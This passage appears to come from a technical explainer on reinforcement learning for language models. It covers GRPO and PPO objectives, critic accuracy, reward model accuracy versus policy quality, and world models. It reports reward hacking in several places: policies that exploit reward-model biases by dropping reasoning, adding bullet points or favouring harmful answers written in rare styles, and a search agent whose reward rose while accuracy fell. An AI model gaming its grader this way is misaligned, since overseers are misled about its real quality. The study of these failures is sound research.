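The arcsine result assumes very large groups. Davis and Recht derived a formula for groups of any size, and it shows that small groups weaken the effect considerably. The table gives the weight that GRPO puts on a small gain in success rate, ignoring the small constant that software adds to the standard deviation:

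| Current success rate | Very large group | Group of 8 | Group of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 10.0 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 10% or 90% | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1 |

GRPO maximizes the plain success rate when it uses groups of two. With groups of eight, it favours very hard and very easy prompts only slightly, because most groups sampled for those prompts have identical rewards and contribute nothing to the gradient.

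Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, independently reached the same arcsine objective and stated that it also requires one update per batch, so that clipping has no effect, and no KL penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also proves the result and describes finite groups as a noisy estimate of it.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues used the same reasoning to interpret a common modification of GRPO, which multiplies each prompt's gradient by the model's failure rate on that prompt to emphasize hard prompts. The modified algorithm maximizes $\arcsin\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The added term is largest at $p = 0.5$, so it discourages the model from becoming completely certain. They argue that the remaining variety may help the model find other solutions.

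### When the surrogate rises and the reward falls

PPO's clipped loss depends on the assumption that, close to the current policy, changes that improve the surrogate also improve the return. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* on three simulated robot tasks, Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper. They trained small networks with PPO and with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), an older method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Each update used about 2,000 state-action pairs, which was standard at the time.

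"A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients" measured the accuracy of gradient estimates at various points in training. For Humanoid, it compared ordinary estimates with a near-exact gradient computed from ten million state-action pairs. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For estimates from 2,000 pairs, the similarity was low, and sometimes zero or negative. It fell as training went on and was lower on harder tasks. The agents kept improving anyway, so gradient estimates can be very inaccurate and still be useful over many updates.

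"A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients" measured the surrogate objective and the true reward at points along the direction of a policy update. The two agreed fairly well early in training. Later, with the usual amount of data, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the reward. Using several orders of magnitude more data largely fixed this for TRPO. For PPO, the update direction consistently led to lower reward even with the extra data, so noise from limited sampling can't be the whole explanation.

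The reward was also hard to measure, because estimates from a typical batch were too noisy to distinguish good weights from bad ones. Estimates from many more episodes showed that the reward varied smoothly with the weights. An engineer who tracks the return instead of the policy loss therefore needs enough episodes to average out the noise.

These results come from three robot tasks and networks with two layers of 64 units, so they don't establish how often the surrogate is misleading in language-model training, which starts from a capable model and often uses larger batches. But some of the same caution applies. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter language model with PPO and found that 2 to 16 updates per batch made training unstable, with the policy's entropy either collapsing or drifting upward. With one update on each full batch, training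 stayed stable for hundreds of steps. The surrogate's gradient is valid in that setting, but its value carries no information.

### What the value loss measures

The critic's loss is an ordinary prediction error. When a language model gets a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end and there is no discounting, the critic's usual target at every token is that final reward. The best possible prediction is then the probability that the answer will be right, given the text so far.

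But the value loss still depends on the policy as well as the critic. Suppose a critic always predicts the current average success rate $p$. Its mean squared error is $p(1-p)$. The critic is equally uninformative at every success rate, but its error rises from 0.09 to 0.25 as the policy improves from 10% to 50% success, then falls back to 0.09 as the policy reaches 90%.

Engineers therefore often log explained variance as well:

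$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of (return} - \text{predicted value)}}{\text{variance of return}}.$$

A critic that predicts returns perfectly scores 1, and one that always predicts the same value scores 0, so the critic in this example scores 0 at all three stages. The score is negative if a critic's errors vary more than the returns do. Constant errors don't affect the score, so adding 0.3 to every prediction leaves it unchanged.

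Ilyas and colleagues found that the value loss could be low even when the critic's errors were large. On new data from Walker2d, their critics' predictions closely matched the training targets but differed from the true values by about 50%. On the states used for training, the predictions were also close to the actual returns.

Part of the reason is that PPO usually builds its targets with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which combines observed rewards with the critic's own earlier predictions. A setting called $\lambda$ controls the mixture, and at $\lambda = 1$ the target uses only observed rewards. Ilyas and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$ and a discount factor of 0.99. If a critic trained with these settings is 100 too high everywhere, its targets far from the end of an episode are also 83 too high, so the loss reflects only the difference of 17. The same cancellation makes the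 Bellman error unreliable.

### Why an inaccurate critic still helps

The critic is still useful despite these errors. Agents that Ilyas and colleagues trained without any baseline earned almost ten times less reward than agents trained with one. The critic mainly supplies the baseline, and a baseline doesn't have to be accurate to reduce noise.

The coin-flipping agent shows why. When it goes, it estimates the gradient with respect to the log-odds of going by subtracting the baseline from the return and halving the result. When it stops, it does the same calculation but reverses the sign. Stopping returns 5, and going returns 18 or 0 after discounting.

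| Baseline | Average gradient | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 22.4 |
| 3.5 or 10.5 (50% wrong) | 1 | 13.2 |
| 7 (the true value) | 1 | 10.1 |

The average is the same in every row, so a bad baseline doesn't bias the update. A baseline that is 50% too high or too low removes three quarters of the variance that a perfect one would remove. The rest of the variance comes from the game and the agent's own choice.

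The benefit of a baseline grows with the size of the returns. If the rewards for stopping and going were both 100 higher, the variance would be 2,872 without a baseline, 726 with a critic's estimate that is wrong by half, and still 10.1 with the true value.

Ilyas and colleagues found the same order in their robot experiments. The true values reduced the variance of the gradient far more than the critic did, and at the usual batch size the critic reduced it only slightly compared with no baseline. The researchers could not explain why such a small reduction made such a large difference to reward, and they left open whether the critic helps in some other way.

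A sufficiently bad critic is worse than a simple average. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, compared a critic with a constant baseline, the mean return of the batch. If the critic's errors are independent of the luck in each episode, the variance of the advantages is

- the variance due to luck plus the variance of the critic's errors, with a critic;
- the variance due to luck plus the variance of the true values across states, with the batch mean.

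The critic is therefore better than the batch mean exactly when its errors vary less than the true values do, which they proved happens if and only if explained variance is positive. Their method, EVPO, computes explained variance on every batch and uses the critic if the result is positive and the batch mean if not.

To test whether errors in the critic harm learning, they also added random noise to a fully trained critic while a language model learned FrozenLake, a small grid game. The model's success rate fell steadily as the noise increased and collapsed at about 20 times the typical value. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, explained variance stayed low for roughly the first 150 steps of ordinary PPO training, and the success rate was low and unstable. Using the batch mean during the early steps, or training the critic alone for 200 steps first, made learning faster and steadier.

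| Best success rate in validation | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (critic) | 0.314 | 0.611 | 0.252 | 0.373 |
| GRPO (no critic) | 0.156 | 0.234 | 0.143 | 0.379 |
| EVPO (switches) | 0.604 | 0.684 | 0.303 | 0.416 |

WebShop is a simulated online shop. Each figure is the best checkpoint's result on 32 prompts with 16 attempts each, so the difference between PPO and GRPO in mathematics is too small to be meaningful. EVPO did best on all four tasks, but its guarantee concerns the variance of the advantages and doesn't ensure a higher return.

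### A critic that can't compare steps

A critic can have high explained variance without distinguishing good reasoning steps from bad ones. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with a 95% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. A critic whose predictions depend only on the prompt type predicts 0.95 or 0.05 at every token, so it gives every step in an answer the same value. The variance of the returns is 0.25 and the variance of the critic's errors is 0.0475, so its explained variance is still 0.81.

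Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, found something close to this in practice. After searching extensively for good PPO settings, they trained language models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on school-level (GSM8K) and competition-level (MATH) mathematics problems. The critics' explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which they took as a sign of good training.

The model completed each partial solution 256 times, and the share of correct answers was taken as that partial solution's true value. For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose gradually to 65%. The critic often gave high values to partial solutions that almost never succeeded and low values to ones that almost always did. Its errors grew toward the end of a solution, perhaps because later steps resemble the training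 data less.

They then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, this happened only slightly more often than the one time in five expected by chance.

This test is hard because most steps barely change the chance of success, and the best of five may be only slightly better than the rest. Even with 256 completions, the estimate of each true value has a standard error of up to 0.03. But the proposed alternative faced the same difficulties and still consistently identified the best step with high accuracy.

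That alternative, VinePPO, replaces the critic with direct sampling. At each step of a solution, the current model writes nine completions, and their average reward is used as the estimated value. The advantage of a step is the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it. This sampling is possible because a language model can restart from any point given the text so far, whereas a physical robot can't easily return to an earlier state.

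VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and the other methods compared, for both models and both datasets. The extra sampling made each iteration up to five times slower for the small model and up to twice as slow for the large one, but in the timing comparison VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy sooner. The small model took a ninth of the steps and a third of the time, and the large model took about 36% of the steps and two-thirds of the time. VinePPO also had higher test accuracy than PPO at the same training accuracy. Increasing the number of completions from one to three to nine improved results each time.

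Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the gain to more accurate values, since the two methods otherwise share their settings. But their PPO used $\lambda = 1$, so its advantage was the final reward minus the value before the step. Under that formula, a useless step in a successful solution still gets credit for the success, whereas VinePPO gives it an advantage near zero. Some of the improvement may therefore come from how VinePPO uses the values.

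### Better critics in 2025 and 2026

Many engineers dropped the critic because of results like these and the memory needed to store a second large model. In several later studies, researchers trained better critics instead.

Li and colleagues trained a critic for 800 steps of PPO on mathematics problems, using about 560,000 graded answers. Its explained variance rose from −32 to about 0.55. They also measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 by chance.

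Across all problems, the critic's AUC was 0.958 after the first 256 tokens of an answer, largely because the critic recognized which problems were hard. Among attempts at the same problem, its AUC was near chance after 256 tokens and rose to 0.84 after 4,096. The early result matches the example of easy and hard prompts, and the later rise shows that a critic can also learn to judge the reasoning itself. Across nine checkpoints of this critic, explained variance correlated with its ability to rank finished attempts at the same problem ($r = 0.91$).

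Explained variance was a good guide to progress within one run. It doesn't seem to be comparable between runs, since the critics in the VinePPO study had higher scores and still ranked next steps with near-chance accuracy. Part of the difference comes from the tests, because comparing single steps is harder than comparing long stretches of reasoning. The score also depends on the mix of problems, because a set with very easy and very hard problems has more variance that a critic can explain without assessing any reasoning.

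A critic that ranks answers well can still be poorly calibrated. In Li and colleagues' checkpoints, the best cutoff between right and wrong answers ranged from 0.46 to 1.08, even though a probability can't exceed 1. The critic also gave lower scores to longer answers with the same problem and outcome. As a baseline, such a critic only adds noise. When the researchers used its raw score as the reward, the policy exploited the bias and stopped reasoning.

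In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) provide the clearest evidence that a more accurate critic produces a better policy. They gave the critic information hidden from the policy, such as the correct answer or a solved Sudoku grid. This doesn't bias the gradient as long as the information doesn't depend on what the policy writes next. They used $\lambda = 1$, so the critic could affect learning only by reducing variance.

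The better-informed critic led to a higher training reward than an ordinary critic in all four experiments, and also beat the group average in the three that included that comparison. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where an ordinary critic must work out much of the puzzle to judge whether a partly filled grid can still be completed. In a program-reasoning task, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average, while a critic that could also see the other answers in the group and their rewards did better than both. Each experiment had only two or three runs per method.

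Critics often start out predicting returns much worse than a constant would. *T1*, a 2026 study of agents that use a computer terminal, recorded an initial explained variance of −33.6, which means the variance of the critic's errors was almost 35 times that of the returns. Explained variance was negative in 30 of 58 logged steps. When *T1* trained the critic for one pass over the data before changing the policy, explained variance never went negative and levelled off between 0.71 and 0.86.

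How accurate the critic needs to be depends on how the algorithm uses it. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trains models to use tools and computes each advantage as the difference between two of the critic's predictions, so an error in either prediction directly affects the update. Its method overtook a PPO baseline on held-out questions at about the point where the critic's explained variance passed 0.60, around step 100 for the larger model and step 150 for the smaller one. With only two models, the timing could be a coincidence, and 0.60 is not a general threshold.

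Adding a critic can also make results worse. *LightningRL* (2026) trained a diffusion language model, which fills in blocks of text in parallel instead of writing one token at a time. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 80.7% with a critic and 90.3% without one. The study suggests that the text changes too abruptly between steps for a critic to learn stable values, but it did not test this explanation.

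## Does a learned reward model or world model with low error produce a good policy?

Policy-gradient methods train an agent to get higher scores, so their results depend on whether the scores are accurate. The scores often come from a reward model trained on human judgments. For robots and games, engineers may also train a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action, and let the agent plan or practise inside it.

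Reward models and world models learn from a fixed set of examples, so low held-out error shows only that they are accurate on similar data. Optimizing a policy against such a model favours behaviour that the model rates highly. This leads the policy to answers and situations that were rare or absent in training, especially those that the model overrates.

### How low the error has to be

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this failure an error-regret mismatch. The reward model has a low error on its training distribution, but the policy that maximizes its scores has a large regret under the true reward. To study when this can happen, they define safe data distributions. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\hat R$ the learned one and $D$ the distribution of state-action pairs in the training data. $D$ is safe for an error level $\varepsilon$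 and a regret level $L$ if every reward model with

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a) - R(s,a)|}{\text{range of } R}\right] \le \varepsilon$$

leads to a policy with regret below $L$. They rescale regret so that the best policy has 0 and the worst has 1.

If the data give every state-action pair some probability, a small enough error always guarantees low regret. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives a sufficient condition:

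$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\text{range of expected returns}}{\text{range of } R}\cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L.$$

This threshold is at most a factor of $\sqrt 2$ too strict. It is proportional to the probability of the rarest state-action pair in the data. A language model has so many possible answers that most have almost no probability, so reaching the required error could take an infeasible amount of training.

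If $\varepsilon$ and $L$ are fixed in advance, many data distributions are unsafe. A distribution is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least $L$ and visits only states and actions that together make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the data. A reward model can then give that policy enormous rewards and still have a low average error, provided it is exactly right everywhere else. If 100 policies with a regret of at least $L$ visit entirely separate states and actions, at least one of them gets no more than 1% of the data, however the engineer collects it, so no dataset is safe when $\varepsilon$ is above 1%.

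Fluri's example is a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalize harmful answers. A harmful answer can be written in countless styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. The training data will contain hardly any answers in that style, so the reward model can overrate harmful ones with almost no effect on its measured error.

### A rare answer with the wrong score

The table shows an invented case with one prompt, three possible answers and two reward models.

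| Answer | True reward | Share of data | First model's score | Second model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | 60% | 1 | 0.8 |
| Vague | 0.5 | 39.9% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Harmful, in an odd style | 0 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.2 |

The first model is wrong only about the harmful answer, so its average error is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. The second is wrong by 0.2 about everything, so its average error is 100 times larger. Yet the second model produces the better policy, because maximizing its score means always giving the helpful answer, which has zero regret. A policy that maximizes the first model's score always gives the harmful answer and has the largest possible regret.

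The harmful answer can overtake the helpful one only if the errors on the two add up to at least 1. The average error is smallest when all the error is on the rare harmful answer, which gives an average of 0.001, so any reward model with a lower average error leads to the right choice. (With $L = 1$, the general condition gives a threshold of 0.0007.) If the harmful answer made up one in a million examples, the threshold would be one millionth. An engineer may also miss the problem in testing, because a random test set of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no harmful ones.

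### What a KL penalty can prevent

With a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ for drifting from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before reinforcement learning, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\hat R(a)/\lambda}.$$

If the reference policy produces the three answers in the same proportions as the data and $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty prevents most of the damage. Training against the first reward model then raises the harmful answer's probability from 0.1% to only 1%, and the helpful answer's from 60% to 80%.

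But an answer that is ten times rarer can be overrated ten times as much for the same average error. If the harmful answer has a probability of 0.01% and a score of 20, the average error is still 0.002, but the penalized policy gives the harmful answer almost every time. Fluri and colleagues proved that, for any fixed penalty weight, a distribution is unsafe if it gives a low enough probability to everything some worst-case policy does. They proved a similar result for language models trained in the usual way, with a reward model fitted to pairwise preferences and a KL penalty. This result applies when every prompt has at least one bad answer that the reference policy is unlikely enough to produce, a condition they expect to be common in practice.

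With the penalty, the trained policy is guaranteed to be better than the reference policy if the data cover everything and the error is small enough, unless the reference was already optimal for the penalized objective.

These worst-case results cover reward models that ordinary training may never produce, and they allow unlimited scores. If the engineer capped scores at 2 in the last example, the harmful answer's probability would rise only to about 0.1%. Fluri and colleagues do not determine how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause.

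They also assume that training reaches the best policy for the learned reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies training before it reaches that point, using a simplified policy, a single prompt and rewards between −1 and 1. It finds that errors on sufficiently improbable answers barely affect training of limited length, because an answer's influence on the policy gradient is proportional to its probability. A model that samples eight answers per prompt would see the 0.1% answer in fewer than one group in a hundred. But in the paper's bound, the probability below which an error is harmless shrinks exponentially with training time. The two results are compatible because a rare error that has little effect early in training can still determine where a long run ends.

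### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Engineers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks the same way people do. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy. They trained ten eight-billion-parameter reward models, flipping the preference labels on a different fraction of the training pairs for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they trained a policy on the copy and measured how much of the possible improvement in true reward it achieved.

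The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.61 for PPO and 0.75 for best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems harsh for these figures, but they also found that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. Their design probably overstates how well accuracy predicts the result, because random label flips make a reward model noisier without giving it a systematic flaw, such as a preference for long answers, that a policy could learn to exploit.

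In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models with PPO to answer factual questions. They used reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, saved at different points in their training. On all three criteria, moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies.

The evidence for this is weak, because Chen and colleagues scored the policies with other reward models that were hardly more accurate than the best ones under test. For relevance, the evaluator was 69.6% accurate, while the reward models under test ranged from 49% to 69%. The best policy was also selected from many combinations of reward model and training length, so its reward model could easily have had mid-range accuracy by chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models cause overfitting. They also observed that the most successful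 reward models gave more varied scores than the most accurate ones for relevance and completeness, but not for factuality.

### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

A reward model's ranking accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but a policy gradient also depends on the distances between them. Suppose a policy gives a good and a bad answer with equal probability. If their scores are 1 and 0, the gradient of the expected score with respect to the log-odds of the good answer is 0.25. If the scores are 0.51 and 0.50, the ranking is just as accurate, but the gradient is 0.0025.

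Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation by reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers that the policy currently gives to a prompt. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}.$$

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result holds for the true reward as well as the learned one, however accurate the reward model is. Multiplying every score by a constant raises the variance, but this doesn't help if the model gives widely different scores to answers the policy never produces and nearly equal scores to the ones it does.

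Razin and colleagues tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. A sixth ranked every pair correctly but had its scores compressed into a narrow range. They put all the scores on a common scale before using them to train the policy.

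| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes over the training prompts), training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. The gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. There were only six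 reward models, and the researchers designed one of them to be accurate but slow to raise the true reward, so the negative correlation partly reflects that choice.

The advantage of high variance didn't last with longer training against a learned reward model, because the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Accuracy protects against this, so a less accurate reward model can be better for a short run but worse for a long one. The best reward model also depends on the policy, because the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one language model's typical answers and nearly identical scores to another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, no reward model was best for all of them.

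The policy-gradient algorithm in these experiments, RLOO, subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward, but doesn't divide by the rewards' standard deviation. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) notes that a wider spread of rewards therefore acts like a higher learning rate. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which cancels the effect of shrinking all the reward differences within a group of answers by the same factor.

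Shang and colleagues found that some reward errors speed up learning. If a mediocre answer is much more common than the best one, training first concentrates on the mediocre answer and can stall there for a long time. Scoring the mediocre answer too low avoids this. They saw the same effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only fully correct answers could lead it to learn both.

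### Larger reward models in 2025 and 2026

In later experiments with larger models, a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers was also an unreliable guide to how much the policy improved. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with one to three billion parameters against 13 public reward models. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Leaving out of the accuracy measure the errors that their theory predicts are harmless usually improved the correlation, but not beyond 0.4.

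*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compares two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. Their scores differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues used each model to train the same eight-billion-parameter policy, and the training reward rose steadily in both runs. In periodic tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

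A stronger model then checked the reasoning behind the correct choices. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had unsound reasons, such as preferring a comforting answer because it used bullet points, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. A reward model that favours bullet points is accurate as long as good answers happen to have them, but a policy can learn to add them without improving anything else. The comparison involves only two reward models, so other differences between them may also have contributed.

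*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varied only the size of the reward model. Each reward model checked science answers against a list of criteria, and the policy trained with GRPO. GPT-4o supplied the reference judgments and scored the final policies. The score before training was 0.232.

| Size of reward model (parameters) | Agreement with reference (F1 score) | Score of trained policy |
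|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The most accurate reward model produced the worst of the four policies, though all four were much better than the starting point. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger reward models gave too many answers nearly the same extreme score, leaving GRPO little variation to learn from. This resembles Razin and colleagues' explanation. But standard GRPO magnifies small differences within a group, so the problem may be that the remaining differences were mostly noise.

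*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared creative-writing reward models that reason before choosing between two stories with ones that answer at once. The reasoning models were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the models that answered at once trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to a 32-billion-parameter evaluator. One reasoning model also worked better at an earlier stage of its training, when it was 79.2% accurate, than at a later stage, when it was 82.3% accurate.

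The evaluator in that study also answers immediately, so it may have the same biases as the reward models that did well. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the apparent winner in 42, close to chance. The winning policies were also repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories began with the same line.

Larger reward models often produced better policies, even where accuracy was misleading. Raychev and colleagues got their best results for a four-billion-parameter policy with a 14-billion-parameter reward model that answered at once. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that the largest produced the best policy on a benchmark of open-ended chat. Training with the smallest led the policy to write longer answers. In *QUBRIC* (2026), by contrast, a judge with 32 billion parameters was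 about as good for training as one with 235 billion.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how widely the reward models in each study differed. Wen and colleagues deliberately corrupted theirs to different degrees, so accuracy was fairly informative about policy quality. Among strong models with similar accuracy, other properties matter more. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that the top models' scores on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, correlated negatively with the quality of the policies trained with them.

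The optimization method matters too. Best-of-$n$ sampling chooses among answers the original model already gives, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. PPO changes which answers the model gives. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models built from a different base model than the policy, or trained on different prompts, could do well on the benchmark and in best-of-$n$ sampling but lagged behind in PPO.

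These studies suggest testing candidate reward models on the policy's own answers, checking how well they separate those answers, and comparing them through short training runs with an independent evaluator. They give little reason to prefer an inaccurate reward model.

### Better predictions and worse control

An agent with a world model relies on predictions of what will happen as well as how good it will be. In 2020, Nathan Lambert and co-workers introduced the term "objective mismatch" for the difference between the goals of predicting accurately and acting well. Their experiments showed that a model's accuracy can correlate poorly with the performance of a controller that uses it, as *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) recounts. The usual loss measures how accurately the model predicts the next observation, including details that don't affect the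 reward.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that a very simple world model can lead to a wrong decision even with unlimited data from every action. Suppose a delivery robot must choose between two routes. For each route, the model predicts whether the parcel arrives and whether each of nine street lights is on, but it must give all ten outcomes the same probability.

| | Parcel arrives | Each light is on | Best-fitting single probability |
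|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 80% | 30% | (0.8 + 9 × 0.3)/10 = 35% |
| Route 2 | 60% | 50% | (0.6 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 51% |

The model predicts that the parcel is more likely to arrive by route 2, so the robot takes the worse route. In general, if a route has arrival probability $q$ and each of $d$ irrelevant facts has probability $m$, the model wrongly prefers route 2 when

$$d\,(m_2 - m_1) > q_1 - q_2 > 0.$$

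A model that could give each fact its own probability would choose correctly. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) makes the same point more generally. A world model that is accurate everywhere is good enough for planning. A network of limited size can't be accurate everywhere, but it can support good control by being accurate only where the task requires it.

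Planning also exposes the model to unfamiliar situations, because a planner searches for actions with good predicted outcomes and may find ones for which the predictions are wrong. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports an example from LunarLander, a simulated landing task. The world model's validation loss and its error over several steps kept falling during training, but the return of a planner using the same checkpoints could rise, peak and then collapse. Earlier versions of the paper claimed that a new score could identify good checkpoints without running the planner, but the latest version no longer makes this claim.

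One response is to train the model with a loss that penalizes errors according to their effect on decisions. Value-aware model learning gives more weight to prediction errors that change the estimated values. A related method gives more weight to states and actions where the policy gradient is large. In the delivery example, a model trained with a loss that counted only the parcel would give the routes their correct values of 80% and 60%. But a value-aware loss needs value estimates, which may be wrong and which change as the policy improves.

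*Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) trains a humanoid robot's controller with measured returns instead of learned value estimates. The controller uses a model to plan a short way ahead. Training adjusts its parameters to minimize the squared difference between the long-term value the controller predicts for a recorded series of actions and the return the robot received. This loss ignores details that don't affect the return. But it covers only recorded actions, so a low loss doesn't show that the predictions will hold for the new actions the adjusted controller chooses.

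## What can an overseer conclude from training curves?

People who train language models with reinforcement learning usually watch the training reward. It is a better guide than the losses because it measures the quantity the algorithm optimizes. A rising curve shows that the model's answers score higher with the training grader on the training tasks, but the answers may not be better, and the model may still behave badly in situations the grader never scores.

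### How reward can rise while answers get worse

Reward overoptimization happens when a policy's score keeps rising but the quality of its behaviour falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its judgments, and optimized language models against the smaller ones. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its training score kept rising, while its gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

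$$\text{gold score} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL from the starting policy}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when the KL is about 20 and is back to zero when the KL is about 148. An engineer can't find this peak from the training curves, because estimating $\alpha$ and $\beta$ requires gold scores.

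Jacek Karwowski and co-workers gave a geometric explanation in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In an invented example of the idea, a model's answers have accuracy $x$ and polish $y$, neither of which can be negative. Limited space means that $2x + y$ can't exceed 3. People want accuracy, but the grader rewards $x + y$. Starting from zero, training raises both equally until they reach 1 and the space runs out. After that, the reward can increase only if the model gives up accuracy for polish, so training moves toward $x = 0$, $y = 3$. The reward rises throughout, from 0 to 2 to 3, while accuracy rises to 1 and then falls back to 0.

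The training reward rises more slowly after the true reward starts to fall, but reward curves also flatten when a model has little left to learn. Karwowski and co-workers derived a rule for stopping training before the true reward falls. The rule requires a limit on how much the two rewards can differ, and it may stop training before the policy is as good as it could be.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a model that answered questions with a search tool. Its reward was a weighted sum of five terms. The model gained reward for correctness, measured by how many words its answer shared with the reference answer, and for grounding, measured by how well its answer matched the passages it had retrieved. It lost reward for excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed tool calls.

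At step 500, the model's held-out answers matched the reference exactly about 26.8% of the time. By step 1,000, the training reward had reached about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to about 19.9%. The model was making about one search per question, and its grounding score was about 88%. Verma writes that reward and accuracy diverged at about step 1,302, but the accompanying table shows that accuracy had fallen by step 1,000. At step 1,302, the training score collapsed as answers ran into the length limit. Doubling the limit didn't prevent another collapse at step 1,416.

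Because the reward was a sum, gains on other terms could make up for a loss of correctness. With invented weights of 1 for correctness and 0.5 for grounding, a model that scores 0.40 on correctness and 0.20 on grounding gets a reward of 0.50. If its correctness falls to 0.30 and its grounding rises to 0.80, its reward rises to 0.70. Plotting each term separately might have revealed such a trade-off even without a held-out test.

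To fix this, Verma multiplied the four other terms by a factor that depends on correctness. The factor is 0 for an answer with no correct words and 0.73 for a perfect one, so a completely wrong answer gets no reward for being grounded and no penalty for wasted searches. Verma reports that this stopped the model from gaining reward by getting worse.

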